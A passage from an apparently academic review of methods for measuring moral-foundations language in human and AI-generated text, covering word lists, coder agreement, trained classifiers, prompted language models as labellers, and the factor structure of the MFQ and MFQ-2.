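The posts contained a fair amount of information about people's moral concerns, but most of it was not in the dictionary's words. Even BERT found very little information about people's concern for fairness.

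In a second analysis, Kennedy and colleagues checked whether people with a stronger moral concern used more of the matching virtue words from MFD 2.0. People one standard deviation above the average in their concern for sanctity used about 42 per cent more sanctity virtue words, holding the other concerns constant. The increase was about 18 per cent for care and 11 per cent for fairness. The analysis detected no increase for loyalty or authority. People who valued loyalty more did write more about team sports and honouring members of the military, and people who valued authority more wrote more about family and daily life, but MFD 2.0 does not count most of that as moral language.

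People who use few loyalty words on Facebook may still care about loyalty, and the same could be true of a model that uses few in its answers. Word counts might be a better guide in answers to moral dilemmas, where the writer has to give reasons, but that would need a separate test.

The study also found that people with stronger sanctity concerns used more sanctity words but about 12 per cent fewer degradation words. This is a reason to count virtue and vice words separately, since adding the two counts partly hides the relationship between people's concerns and the words they use.

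### Liberals, conservatives and the choice of list

The MFD's first success was the finding that liberal and conservative sermons differ in their moral language. In 2020 the psychologist Jeremy Frimer published several studies attempting to replicate this finding, and they supported it only in part, according to Kennedy and colleagues. Wang and Inbar (2020) report in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites* that Frimer found inconsistent links between ideology and moral language in State of the Union addresses, congressional speeches and party platforms, and that the links depended on which dictionary he used.

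Studies of different years can also disagree for political reasons, even if they all measure moral language perfectly. Wang and Inbar analysed 687,360 tweets by members of Congress from 2016 to early 2018, measuring how close each tweet's words were in meaning to a few key words for each foundation. Democrats used more language related to all five foundations than Republicans did, including the three that MFT associates with conservatives. The gap widened in nearly every category after Donald Trump won the presidency. In congressional speeches from 1981 to 2017, both parties used more of most kinds of moral language when they were in the minority.

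If scoring the same texts with a different word list changes the result, politics cannot explain the change. Running a second list is therefore an easy first check, although two lists can also agree because they share a mistake.

### How much human coders agree

Human labels are the usual standard for judging a word list, but people often disagree about them. Simple percentages can hide this. Suppose two coders read 100 answers, each marks ten as loyalty, and they have five of those in common. They agree on 90 answers (five with loyalty and 85 without), although they disagree about most of the answers that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

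kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each coder marked ten answers at random, they would agree on 82 per cent of the answers on average. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly and allows any number of coders.

Agreement between human labellers on moral foundations is often low. In *MoralCLIP* (2025), people labelled 200 images by foundation, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.18 for fairness to 0.42 for care. The paper describes these figures as similar to, and sometimes better than, those for the large collections of labelled tweets and Reddit comments.

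Training can raise agreement, but some of the gain may be artificial. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) trained its annotators to be consistent but also told them not to rely on stereotypes that would help them agree. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) treats low agreement among trained coders as a finding. If they cannot agree that a post expresses authority, the post's connection to authority may be weak or absent, and more training to make them agree would hide that.

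Researchers then have to combine the labels, and the rule they choose matters a great deal. When Nguyen and colleagues merged three collections to train Mformer, they counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator had marked it. They argued that annotators are more likely to overlook a foundation than to mark one that isn't there, and that requiring a majority would have left far fewer examples to train on.

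Suppose three annotators read every text, and each notices loyalty half the time when it is there and wrongly sees it 5 per cent of the time when it isn't. The single-annotator rule labels 88 per cent of the texts with loyalty, but also 14 per cent of those without it. A majority rule labels only 50 per cent of the texts with loyalty, but fewer than 1 per cent of those without it. If loyalty is rare, most of the loyalty labels under the single-annotator rule will be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested the word lists against labels of this kind, so the low AUCs they report for the lists (0.54 to 0.69) partly reflect noise in the labels.

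Disagreement between coders also limits how closely any instrument's scores can correlate with theirs. If two coders' scores correlate at 0.5 because each makes independent mistakes, even a perfect instrument would correlate with either coder at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. In the manifesto study, the lowest correlation between the human scores was 0.79, which gives a limit of about 0.89. Inconsistent highlighting therefore explains little of the lists' poor results. This calculation does not account for mistakes that the four foundation coders shared.

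### When errors average out and when they don't

Researchers still have good reasons to use word lists. They cost almost nothing to run on a million texts, and they give the same scores every time, whereas a company can change or withdraw a language model that researchers use for coding. Word lists are also transparent. Kennedy and colleagues used word categories for their second analysis, even though BERT predicted better, because anyone can see what a category contains. This transparency also let Nguyen and colleagues trace an authority score to the word "father".

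Defenders can also argue that mistakes about single texts matter less in a large sample. A list that overrates one answer will underrate another, and the average may be about right. This works for random errors but not for systematic ones:

difference in average scores = true difference + difference in bias + random error

Quadrupling the number of texts halves the typical random error. It has no effect on the difference in bias.

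Suppose researchers test whether a model gives different advice about mothers and fathers by writing 1,000 dilemmas about a mother, then replacing "mother" with "father". The model gives the same advice both times, in answers of 100 words that name the parent twice. Under MFD 2.0, the "father" answers will score 0.02 higher for authority and the "mother" answers 0.02 higher for care. The researchers might conclude that the model associates fathers with authority, but the association comes from the word list. Using 100,000 dilemmas would only make the false result look more certain.

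Dictionary bias cancels out of a comparison when it affects both scores equally. If two models answer the same dilemmas and mention the parent equally often, "father" adds the same amount to both authority scores. Comparing models on identical prompts is therefore safer than comparing answers about different topics or in different languages. Some bias can remain, though, because models differ in what they tend to say. A model that often recommends "legal advice" will get more authority matches under the MFD than one that recommends talking to a friend.

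### A procedure for checking a score

A researcher with 10,000 answers from each of two models may want to say that model A appeals to loyalty more than model B. The researcher should check the dictionary scores against human readers' judgments of these answers, because a word list that worked on sermons or news may not work on advice.

If loyalty is rare, a random sample will contain too few examples. The researcher can instead draw, for each model, 100 answers that contain loyalty words from the list and 100 that don't. The second group is easy to neglect, but it is needed to find loyalty expressed without listed words. In the sermon study, as Rehbein and colleagues describe it, coders rated passages that contained listed words, so their ratings could reveal false matches but not missed content.

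**Hand-coding.** At least two people code every answer independently, without knowing which model wrote it or what dictionary score it received. Written instructions tell them whether to code all the values an answer mentions or only those it endorses, and whose views to code. Rehbein and colleagues give the example of a conservative politician who said that the Greens were already calling for "fair digital markets". The sentence contains a fairness word, but the speaker does not support the demand. Each coder's labels are worth keeping, along with some background information about the coder. *MFTCXplain* (2025) asked its five annotators about their politics, religion and own moral foundations, since these may bias their labels.

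The researcher first calculates the coders' agreement on each foundation, using kappa or alpha. If the coders barely agree on sanctity, their labels cannot validate a sanctity score. The researcher then compares the dictionary's results with the coders' labels, separately for each model and allowing for how the sample was drawn. Suppose the dictionary flags loyalty in 1,000 of model A's 10,000 answers. The coders find loyalty in 60 of 100 sampled answers that were flagged and in five of 100 that were not. This suggests about 600 loyalty answers among those flagged and 450 among the rest. The dictionary is therefore wrong about 40 per cent of the answers it flags and misses over 40 per cent of the answers that appeal to loyalty. If the error rates for model B are similar, the comparison between the models may still hold. If the dictionary misses far fewer of model B's loyalty answers, the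 scores will overstate how often B appeals to loyalty relative to A.

Finally, the researcher ranks the listed words by how much each adds to the loyalty score and reads about 20 uses of each top word. If "fellow*" mostly matches "fellowship" in answers about academic careers, the researcher removes it and rescores all the answers. If model A no longer leads, the original result depended on that word. In that case, the hand-coded sample gives a better estimate of the difference between the models, though with a wider margin of error.

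## Labelling with trained classifiers and prompted language models

Word lists miss moral content that people express in ordinary phrases, largely because they treat each word separately. Researchers have mostly replaced them with instruments that take the whole text as input. A trained classifier learns from thousands of texts that people have labelled by foundation, then scores each new text on every foundation. A prompted language model receives the text with a written instruction and returns a yes or no for every foundation. Researchers judge both instruments against human labels.

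### The labelled corpora

Most of this work uses three collections of labelled text. One of them, the Twitter corpus, has about 35,000 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports that 23 trained annotators labelled the tweets, usually with three or four annotators per tweet, and marked virtues and vices separately.

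The news corpus reuses the highlights used to build the eMFD. Nguyen and colleagues split the 1,010 articles into about 34,000 sentences and labelled a sentence with a foundation if any part of it fell inside a highlight for that foundation. Each reader looked for one foundation per article, so a sentence may lack a loyalty label because nobody read that article for loyalty.

The Reddit corpus has 17,886 comments on American politics, French politics and everyday life. Its annotators split fairness into equality and proportionality, and used an extra label, "thin morality", for moral judgments with no clear foundation. When Nguyen and colleagues merged the three corpora, they recombined equality and proportionality into fairness and counted thin morality as no foundation. Their classifier is therefore not trained to distinguish a comment that just calls someone's behaviour wrong from one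 that makes no moral judgment.

Counting a foundation as present when at least one annotator marks it also makes it appear more common. Annotators marked loyalty in 13.6 per cent of individual judgments of tweets, but under this rule 31 per cent of tweets count as loyalty, compared with 11 per cent of Reddit comments. Some of the difference between tweets and Reddit comments comes from their topics, and some from the number of annotators per text and the instructions annotators received.

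### Embeddings and the vec-tionary

Word embeddings, which helped to build MFD 2.0, can also score words that no list contains. The simplest method computes the average vector of a few seed words for a foundation and the average vector of all the words in the text, then takes the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that this method did slightly worse than counting words, probably because one moral word barely changes the average of a whole text.

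The "vec-tionary", introduced in 2025, combines an embedding with the eMFD. For each foundation, its developers looked for an axis in the embedding that runs from vice to virtue. They gave each eMFD word's weight the sign of the word's sentiment, so the care weight of "kill", which has a negative sentiment, changed from 0.40 to −0.40. An optimization program then found the axis whose cosines with the words came closest to these signed weights. Every word in the embedding has a cosine with this axis, including words the eMFD doesn't list.

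A text receives three scores per foundation, where *c* is a word's cosine with the axis and *n* is the number of words:

strength = sum of |*c*| ÷ *n*

valence = sum of *c* ÷ *n*

ambivalence = sum of (*c* − valence)² ÷ *n*

Suppose a text has four words with cosines of 0.3, −0.3, 0 and 0 on the care axis. Its strength is 0.15, its valence is 0 and its ambivalence is 0.045. A text of four neutral words has the same valence, but its strength and ambivalence are 0. The developers had in mind texts such as a tweet about both saving immigrants' lives and threats to local safety, where care and harm words cancel out in the valence score.

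In a test of the vec-tionary, 3,473 people compared pairs of tweets about COVID-19, and their answers were used to rank 2,000 tweets for each foundation. The vec-tionary came closer to this human ranking than the eMFD did for care, loyalty and authority, with no significant difference for fairness and sanctity. The gains were small in absolute terms. In one comparison for care, similarity to the human ranking rose from 0.12 to 0.16, on a scale where identical rankings score 1. The vec-tionary still averages over single words, so it can't distinguish "it would be wrong to betray your brother" from the same words in another order.

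### Mformer

Mformer, the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained, takes word order into account. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, by continuing its training on labelled examples. They made five copies, one for each foundation, and each copy gives a text a score between 0 and 1. A single model that scored all five foundations at once had a clearly lower AUC.

They trained on nine tenths of the merged corpora and tested on the rest. The ranges below run from the hardest foundation to the easiest, and for the word lists also from the worst list to the best:

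| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.51–0.59 |
| MFD, MFD 2.0 and eMFD | 0.54–0.69 |
| Simple classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.76–0.81 |
| Mformer | 0.83–0.85 |

The scores behind these averages differ widely between corpora. Mformer scored 0.91 for authority in tweets but only 0.71 to 0.75 on news sentences, where the labels are less reliable.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested Mformer on kinds of text absent from its training data. It scored 0.81 to 0.86 on arguments from debate websites, but only 0.65 to 0.75 on the Moral Integrity Corpus, a set of short moral rules drawn from chatbots' replies to Reddit questions. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the human labels partly explain the lower scores. For example, Mformer gave a high fairness score to the rule that it is wrong to fight in an unjust war, which the annotators had not labelled as fairness.

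This test set is the closest to what researchers collect from language models, but the resemblance is limited. The rules average about eight words and state a principle outright, whereas chatbot replies are longer and often leave the principle implicit.

Some of Mformer's mistakes resemble the mistakes a word list makes. It gave a very high sanctity score to a comment that called wage slavery disgusting, although the complaint was about exploitation. It also tended to confuse loyalty with authority, as in a scenario where a head cheerleader boos her own school's team.

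A researcher who wants labels instead of scores has to choose a threshold, and the AUC doesn't indicate which one to use. In one analysis, Nguyen and colleagues counted the 20 per cent of texts that scored highest for each foundation as containing it. This rule can identify the texts that appeal most to loyalty, but it can't show whether loyalty is more common than care, because it makes both equally common.

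The choice of instrument can change a finding. Every foundation except fairness was prominent in Reddit posts about family and marriage when the posts were analysed with MFD 2.0. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty stood out.

### Asking a language model for the labels

Prompting needs no training data, but the wording of the request matters. Earlier researchers had usually asked about one foundation at a time, in separate requests. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, asked for all five labels in a single request and measured the results with F1, which combines two kinds of success:

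precision = correct labels ÷ labels the instrument assigned

recall = correct labels ÷ labels the humans assigned

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the Reddit corpus, asking the model for all the labels at once raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity, with smaller gains for the other labels. Even an F1 of 0.43 could mean that 57 per cent of the authority labels are wrong and that the model misses 57 per cent of the comments that should have one. Adding definitions, worked examples or a request to reason first did not significantly raise F1 any further.

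Chen and colleagues think the combined request helps because foundations tend to occur together, so one label carries information about the others. They tested this with a classifier chain, in which each decision takes other labels as input. They again asked about one foundation at a time, but told the model which of the other four the combined request had found. This raised F1 by 0.09 to 0.29 over plain separate requests, about as much as the combined request did. The result fits their explanation but doesn't test it independently, because the extra labels came from the prompt whose success they wanted to explain.

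If the explanation is right, the model's labels for care and fairness will correlate partly because the model associates the two. In that case, a researcher could not use those correlations as evidence that the individualizing foundations form a group.

Classifiers have also improved. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) adapted an open Llama model with eight billion parameters to make CHARM. They trained it on foundation labels, hate-speech labels and the passages that annotators had marked as evidence. They also supplied it with scores from the eMACD, a crowd-sourced word list for the seven types of cooperation in MAC. The table gives the AUCs from their comparison, averaged over the foundations. The first three rows cover kinds of text that Mformer and CHARM were trained on.

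| Texts | Mformer | MoVa | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Reddit comments | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| News sentences | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Everyday social rules | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Rules from chatbot replies | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Short scenarios of wrongdoing | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Mformer beats the prompted model on the three kinds of text it was trained on but does worse on the other four, so a researcher with unusual texts and no labels is probably better off prompting. Neither method scores above 0.75 on the rules from chatbot replies. The MoVa figures come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A current model may well do better, though errors in the human labels limit how much scores can improve.

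Removing the MAC scores lowered CHARM's F1 on debate arguments from 0.54 to 0.43. Because CHARM relies on these scores, its foundation labels already contain information about cooperation, which makes them a poor choice for comparing MFT with MAC.

Researchers can switch a prompted model to another coding scheme by rewriting the list of categories. Chen and colleagues tried this with three schemes and also ran the prompt on psychological questionnaires. For Schwartz's ten values, the prompt reached an F1 of 0.44 on a set of American arguments, slightly better than a classifier trained on such arguments. It was also right about 87 per cent of the time on language models' answers from a domain new to the trained classifiers in that comparison.

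The common-morality scheme consists of ten rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not deceive". F1 on this scheme ranged from 0.41 to 0.95, depending on the rule and on how ambiguous the scenario was. Some of the model's disagreements with the human labels were reasonable. In one scenario, a person has promised to look after a grandfather's dog, develops an allergy and finds the dog a new home. The annotators labelled this a failure of duty, but the model did not.

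For MAC, Chen and colleagues used 2,436 passages from descriptions of human societies. The prompt with definitions did best for four of the seven types, the prompt without them for two, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies for one. They labelled the top-scoring 5 per cent of passages for each type as positive. Fewer than 1 per cent of the passages concern fairness, so at least four in five of the positive fairness labels must be wrong, however well the model ranks the passages.

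All these results concern whether a value is relevant to a text. A researcher can also ask a prompted model whether the writer endorses loyalty or only mentions it, which a word list cannot determine. But the three large corpora do not label that distinction, so good scores on them don't show that the model gets it right.

### Two opposite verdicts on the same model

In 2025, the same two researchers published two evaluations that seem to contradict each other. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that prompted models overlook a great deal of moral content. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, found that prompted models overlook far less than people do. Both evaluations included Claude Sonnet 4 and the Reddit corpus. The table gives the percentage of texts containing each foundation that Claude failed to mark:

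| Foundation | *The Moral Gap* | *Beyond Human Judgment* |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 31.6 | 5.3 |
| Fairness | 49.3 | 12.3 |
| Loyalty | 53.5 | 8.7 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 16.5 |
| Sanctity | 69.5 | 7.9 |

The two papers differ mainly in what they counted as the correct answer. Their different prompts can't explain much of the gap. In *The Moral Gap*, a prompt that encouraged the models to find more moral content reduced the share of loyalty comments Claude missed to 44.6 per cent but raised its false alarm rate from 10 to 18 per cent. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Claude had a similar false alarm rate for loyalty (19.5 per cent) but missed only 8.7 per cent.

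*The Moral Gap* treated a moral foundation as present if even one annotator labelled it, so a single eccentric or careless label counts as a miss for every model that disagrees. A classifier trained on the same corpus can learn its annotators' habits, which seems to explain part of its advantage over prompted models. For loyalty on Reddit, a fine-tuned classifier had an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.40 for Claude. When Skórski and Landowska trained the classifier on tweets instead, its F1 for loyalty on Reddit was 0.39, though it kept a modest lead over Claude for fairness, authority and sanctity.

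*Beyond Human Judgment* used over 250,000 annotations of more than 100,000 texts from all three corpora, and treated the correct labels as unknown. Its statistical model estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each text is to contain a foundation, both at once. For a single text:

probability that the foundation is present ∝ how common it is × the chance that each annotator would give the label they gave if it were present

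The same calculation for "absent" gives the second value in the comparison. Annotators who often agree with reliable colleagues get more weight. By this standard, the language models missed 19.4 per cent of the moral content on average, and the human annotators missed 52.7 per cent. But the models had a higher rate of false alarms (16.1 per cent, against 10.1 per cent for the human annotators).

However, Skorski and Landowska included the language model under test as one of the annotators, so its own labels helped to determine the correct answers. Suppose that loyalty occurs in 10 per cent of texts, and that three people each mark it in half of the texts where it occurs and in 5 per cent of the texts where it doesn't. If one of them marks a text and the other two don't, the probability that loyalty is present is about 24 per cent. Now add a language model that is estimated to be right 90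 per cent of the time, whether or not loyalty is present. The probability rises to 73 per cent if the model marks the text and falls to 3 per cent if it doesn't. Either way, the estimate moves towards the model's answer, so the model looks more accurate than it would if the correct answers were determined without it.

This problem is worse in the Twitter corpus because, as Ren and colleagues found, its annotators form separate groups with few or no tweets in common, so researchers cannot compare annotators' reliability across the whole corpus. Because the language model labelled every group's tweets, it is the main link between the groups, and the estimates of human reliability depend on its labels.

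In a further check, an independent expert read selected posts where the models had marked much more moral content than the annotators had, and mostly agreed with the models' labels. In one of these posts, a commenter asks whether President Macron should get rid of Algeria's dictator. None of the annotators found moral language in it, while Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Those labels are defensible, but one expert's view of selected posts cannot establish the overall error rates.

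A third approach builds the standard from human labels alone. In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) compared each annotator and GPT-4 with the majority of the remaining annotators. On everyday Reddit comments, GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.66 and the humans 0.59. Comments with contradictory or uncertain labels had been removed, so this shows that GPT-4 does well on the clearer cases. Even on those cases, the human F1 for authority was only 0.21, which makes it doubtful that the annotators shared an idea of what authority is.

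All three approaches are meant to find a single correct label, but some disagreement comes from stable differences between annotators. Ren and colleagues gave a classifier a component that learns each annotator's habits. Its F1 for predicting individual annotators' labels for Twitter posts rose from 0.63 to 0.73, and for sanctity from 0.56 to 0.73. If those differences reflect the annotators' own moral views, Claude may have no single error rate. A researcher can still report how a model compares with annotators under several rules and check whether the conclusion holds under all of them.

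Prompted models can also fail by refusing to answer. In additional experiments for *Beyond Human Judgment*, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rejected about 10 per cent of the Twitter data as abusive or sexual. Such texts probably mention harm and degradation more often than the rest, so dropping them would bias the totals.

### When a model labels its own text

Researchers who study a language model often use another model to label its answers, and the two models may belong to the same family. The labeller's mistakes may then depend on the source of the text.

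Suppose models A and B each appeal to loyalty in 200 of 1,000 answers, and a newer version of A labels all 2,000 answers. It recognizes 90 per cent of A's appeals, because A phrases them in a familiar way, but only 60 per cent of B's. It also wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other answers from each model. It therefore counts 220 appeals for A and 160 for B, so A appears to appeal to loyalty over a third more often than B, although both do so equally often.

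A labeller can also add reasons that are not in the text. The response "I would tell the manager what he did" gives no reason for reporting a brother. A labeller that would have justified the choice by fairness may still mark fairness, so the label describes its own reasoning. When a model labels the outputs of a related model in this way, the two will seem to share values partly because the labeller added its own.

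A second labeller from the same family may share these mistakes, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that their labels are correct. A labeller's consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) reports that the models that did worst in a test on moralizing speech gave the most consistent answers across different prompts.

A human-coded sample can show whether labellers favour their own model families if it includes several writers and several labellers. The researcher collects answers to the same dilemmas from model A, model B and people, and has coders label them without knowing who wrote which. A relative of A and a relative of B then label the same answers, and the researcher calculates each labeller's misses and false alarms separately for each writer. If each labeller misses fewer appeals to loyalty in its own relative's answers than in the other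 model's, the labellers favour their own families. If both miss more of B's appeals, the cause is probably that B expresses loyalty less openly, not favouritism, though the totals still need correcting. The human standard must exclude the labellers' own labels, which *Beyond Human Judgment* included.

A smaller bias takes a larger sample to detect. If a fifth of the answers appeal to loyalty, 200 coded answers per writer contain about 40 appeals, which is enough to distinguish a miss rate of 10 per cent from one of 40 per cent. Distinguishing 10 per cent from 15 per cent would take roughly 1,700 answers per writer.

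Existing data covers only part of this design. The rules drawn from chatbot replies have human labels but no longer contain the chatbots' wording, so researchers can't use them to test whether a labeller is biased towards a familiar style. One of the datasets that Chen and colleagues used is more suitable. It contains 4,472 answers written by language models, averaging about 109 words, which crowdworkers labelled with Schwartz's values. Researchers could test for bias by comparing a labeller's errors across the models that wrote the answers, but they would need new human labels to run the same test for the moral foundations.

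## Judging whether the five foundations are sound categories

Labels that match those of human coders perfectly can still be misleading if the categories are unsound. Loyalty and authority might be the same concern, or sanctity might combine two largely unrelated concerns. Most of the evidence comes from people's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), so it applies only indirectly to labelled text.

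The MFQ has 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. In half of them, people rate how relevant considerations such as "whether or not someone was cruel" are to their moral decisions. In the other half, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history".

### Do people's answers form five groups?

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying traits, called factors, that could explain why some answers go together. If people who find cruelty relevant also tend to find emotional suffering relevant, a general concern about harm may explain both answers. The usual model treats each answer as a sum:

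answer = baseline + loading × strength of the factor + everything else

The loading measures how strongly the answer depends on the factor. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide beforehand which questions belong to which factor, and the model predicts the correlation between each pair of answers. If two questions have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 on the same factor, their answers should correlate at 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6). If the questions belong to different factors that correlate at 0.5, the predicted correlation is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5).

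The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how well such predictions match the data. Its yardstick is a model in which no two answers are related:

CFI = 1 − (misfit of the model ÷ misfit of the model with unrelated answers)

A perfect model scores 1. Researchers usually want at least 0.95, though some accept 0.90.

The MFQ's developers tested it in 2011 on 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries. A model with five correlated factors fitted better than the alternatives they tried, which is the main structural evidence for the theory. But its comparative fit index (CFI) was only 0.82 in the large American sample and between 0.81 and 0.88 in four other regions. Zakharin and Bates (2021) point out in *Remapping the foundations of morality* that another common index, the RMSEA, looked adequate, but that no later study they knew of had found a satisfactory fit.

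Not all researchers who work with language models account for this weakness. Zangari and colleagues cite the 2011 study as robust evidence that the five-factor model appears consistently across cultures, but a model can fit the data better than all its rivals and still describe people's answers poorly.

Two British studies compared several structures. Zakharin and Bates used answers from 2,039 people. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, tested their models on 322 people and added nine questions about liberty. The table gives the CFI for each model:

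| Model | Zakharin and Bates | Harper and Rhodes |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors (individualizing and binding) | 0.70 | – |
| Five factors | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Five factors, grouped into individualizing and binding | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Six factors, including liberty | – | 0.66 |
| Three factors (traditionalism, compassion and liberty) | – | 0.87 |
| Five factors, allowing for question format | 0.84 | – |
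| Seven factors, with format and other adjustments | 0.96 | – |

The three-factor model has an unfair advantage, because Harper and Rhodes kept only 18 questions and dropped some of the worst-performing ones after seeing results from the same sample. Their results still show why five factors fit badly. Loyalty, authority and sanctity scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.73 with one another, so British people who cared about one usually cared about the others. Most questions in the traditionalism factor come from these three foundations.

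Defenders of the theory can blame part of the misfit on the questionnaire. People's answers to the relevance questions correlate partly because the questions share a format. Allowing for this raised the CFI from 0.72 to 0.84 in Zakharin and Bates's data. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (*Measuring Morality*, 2023) also found that modelling the two formats greatly improved the fit, in five samples totalling 464,229 people. In a study of a Muslim society, Francis (2023) found only two factors, one for each format, and each contained questions on all five foundations.

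*Correction* (Zakharin and Bates, 2024) lists earlier results that support the same conclusion. The five-factor model had a comparative fit index of 0.68 to 0.88 with the full questionnaire, but 0.93 or 0.94 in the three samples where researchers used only the relevance questions.

Zakharin and Bates also had to split two foundations to get a good fit, so format does not explain everything. They split loyalty into loyalty to country and loyalty to "clan", meaning family and community. They split sanctity into one factor about disgusting or unnatural acts and another about God's approval, chastity and the roles of men and women. Care and fairness each kept all six of their questions.

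This model reached a CFI of at least 0.95 in a held-out half of the sample and in three of four further samples, but only 0.93 in the fourth, from China. It has 232 parameters, compared with 100 for the plain five-factor model, so it can fit almost any set of answers more easily. The number seven is therefore less certain than the finding that loyalty and sanctity are mixtures.

These results do not show that the labels fail on text. Factor analysis measures which concerns the same people tend to share, while a label describes what a passage says. Even if people who value loyalty usually value authority as well, a reader can tell "stand by your friend" from "obey your manager".

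The poor fit removes the justification for treating a label as a psychological unit. A sanctity label may mean that a model mentioned God's will or that it called something disgusting, and people's concern about one poorly predicts their concern about the other. A researcher can report that 5 per cent of answers contained sanctity language, but would need other evidence to say that those answers all draw on one moral intuition.

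### Comparing countries and groups

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. To test this, researchers check first that the same questions belong to the same factors in every group, then that the loadings are equal, and then that the baselines are equal. Without equal baselines (scalar invariance), researchers cannot safely compare the groups' average scores.

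Suppose a Black and a White American care equally about loyalty. The Black respondent may still disagree with "I am proud of my country's history" because that history includes slavery and segregation. If many Black respondents answer this way, their average loyalty score will understate how much they care about loyalty. Zakharin and Bates describe an American study that did not find scalar invariance between Black and White respondents.

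The most demanding test used a 20-question version of the MFQ with 8,055 people in 27 countries. The researchers first tried the five-factor model in nine of those countries, and in every one it produced at least one correlation between foundations above 1, which is impossible. This usually means that a model has more factors than the data can support. According to Harper and Rhodes, the researchers suggested that the short version may measure only two things, harm and social order.

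The short version of the questionnaire has only four questions per foundation, and the researchers always asked them in the same order, which may have inflated some correlations. But two other psychological questionnaires did better with the same respondents, so the sample alone does not explain the short version's weaker results.

Even the division into individualizing and binding foundations may be partly American. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier comparison in which Americans' answers formed two separate clusters, one for care and fairness and one for loyalty, authority and sanctity. In Iranians' answers, all five foundations were densely connected. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society that supplies most participants in psychology studies.

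*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, concludes that the MFQ appears to work well in Western societies but has limited structural support elsewhere. Given the British results, the claim about Western societies is too favorable. However, Harper and Rhodes cite a study suggesting that the lack of invariance does not change the conclusions about ideological differences.

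For machine text, invariance matters most when researchers compare a model with people. If they give a model the MFQ and find its scores closer to the American average than to the Iranian one, the result may depend on how Iranians read the questions. Labelling text avoids that problem but can create a similar one, because an instruction to obey one's parents may express deference in one language community and affection in another. Coders from each community should therefore label a shared sample before anyone compares the totals.

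### The revised questionnaire and the split in fairness

Atari and colleagues, who include some of the theory's original developers, accepted much of this criticism and wrote a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2. They started with 116 statements and narrowed them to 50 using responses from 3,360 people in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then tested the 50 on 3,902 people in 19 other countries and kept 36, six for each of six foundations. People rate how well each statement describes them, so the questionnaire no longer mixes two formats. The MFQ-2 splits fairness into two foundations, equality and proportionality. The other four are care, loyalty, authority and purity, which is the questionnaire's name for sanctity.

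Two features of the test made it easier for the six-factor model to reach its high CFI of 0.979. Atari and colleagues chose the final statements using the same data, and they let every statement load on every factor, so a statement that belonged elsewhere did little to lower the fit. When they ran a stricter multigroup confirmatory analysis across the 19 countries, the CFI was 0.896, just under even the lenient threshold. That is still higher than the full original questionnaire scored with five factors in any of the earlier studies that Zakharin and Bates list.

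The individual loadings show where the categories remain weak. "The human body should be treated like a temple" loaded more on authority (0.37) than on purity (0.21). A statement about sports team members' loyalty to each other also loaded more on authority (0.36) than on loyalty (0.10). The three statements that loaded most on loyalty (0.70 to 0.83) all concern loyalty to one's country or defending it.

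Loyalty in models' advice often means something other than patriotism. The whistleblowing study, for example, asked about friends and family. If a researcher codes advice about standing by a brother as "loyalty," findings about people with high MFQ-2 loyalty scores may not apply to it.

The MFQ-2 is clearly more reliable than the original MFQ. Reliability is how consistently a set of questions measures one thing, and researchers usually want a score of at least 0.70. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) gives a figure as low as 0.24 for loyalty in the original. Atari and colleagues report 0.73 to 0.95 for the MFQ-2 across all foundations and countries, using omega, which allows for some questions reflecting a foundation more strongly than others. *The immorality of too much money* (2025) uses Cronbach's alpha, an older measure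 that usually gives lower values, and reports 0.68 for purity in both Argentina and Belgium.

Comparisons between countries also improved, except for purity. Atari and colleagues used a method that allows up to 25 per cent of the parameters to differ between groups. Care, equality, proportionality and authority passed, and loyalty narrowly passed, with 24.6 per cent of its baselines differing. For purity, 39.5 per cent differed, and Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing countries' averages.

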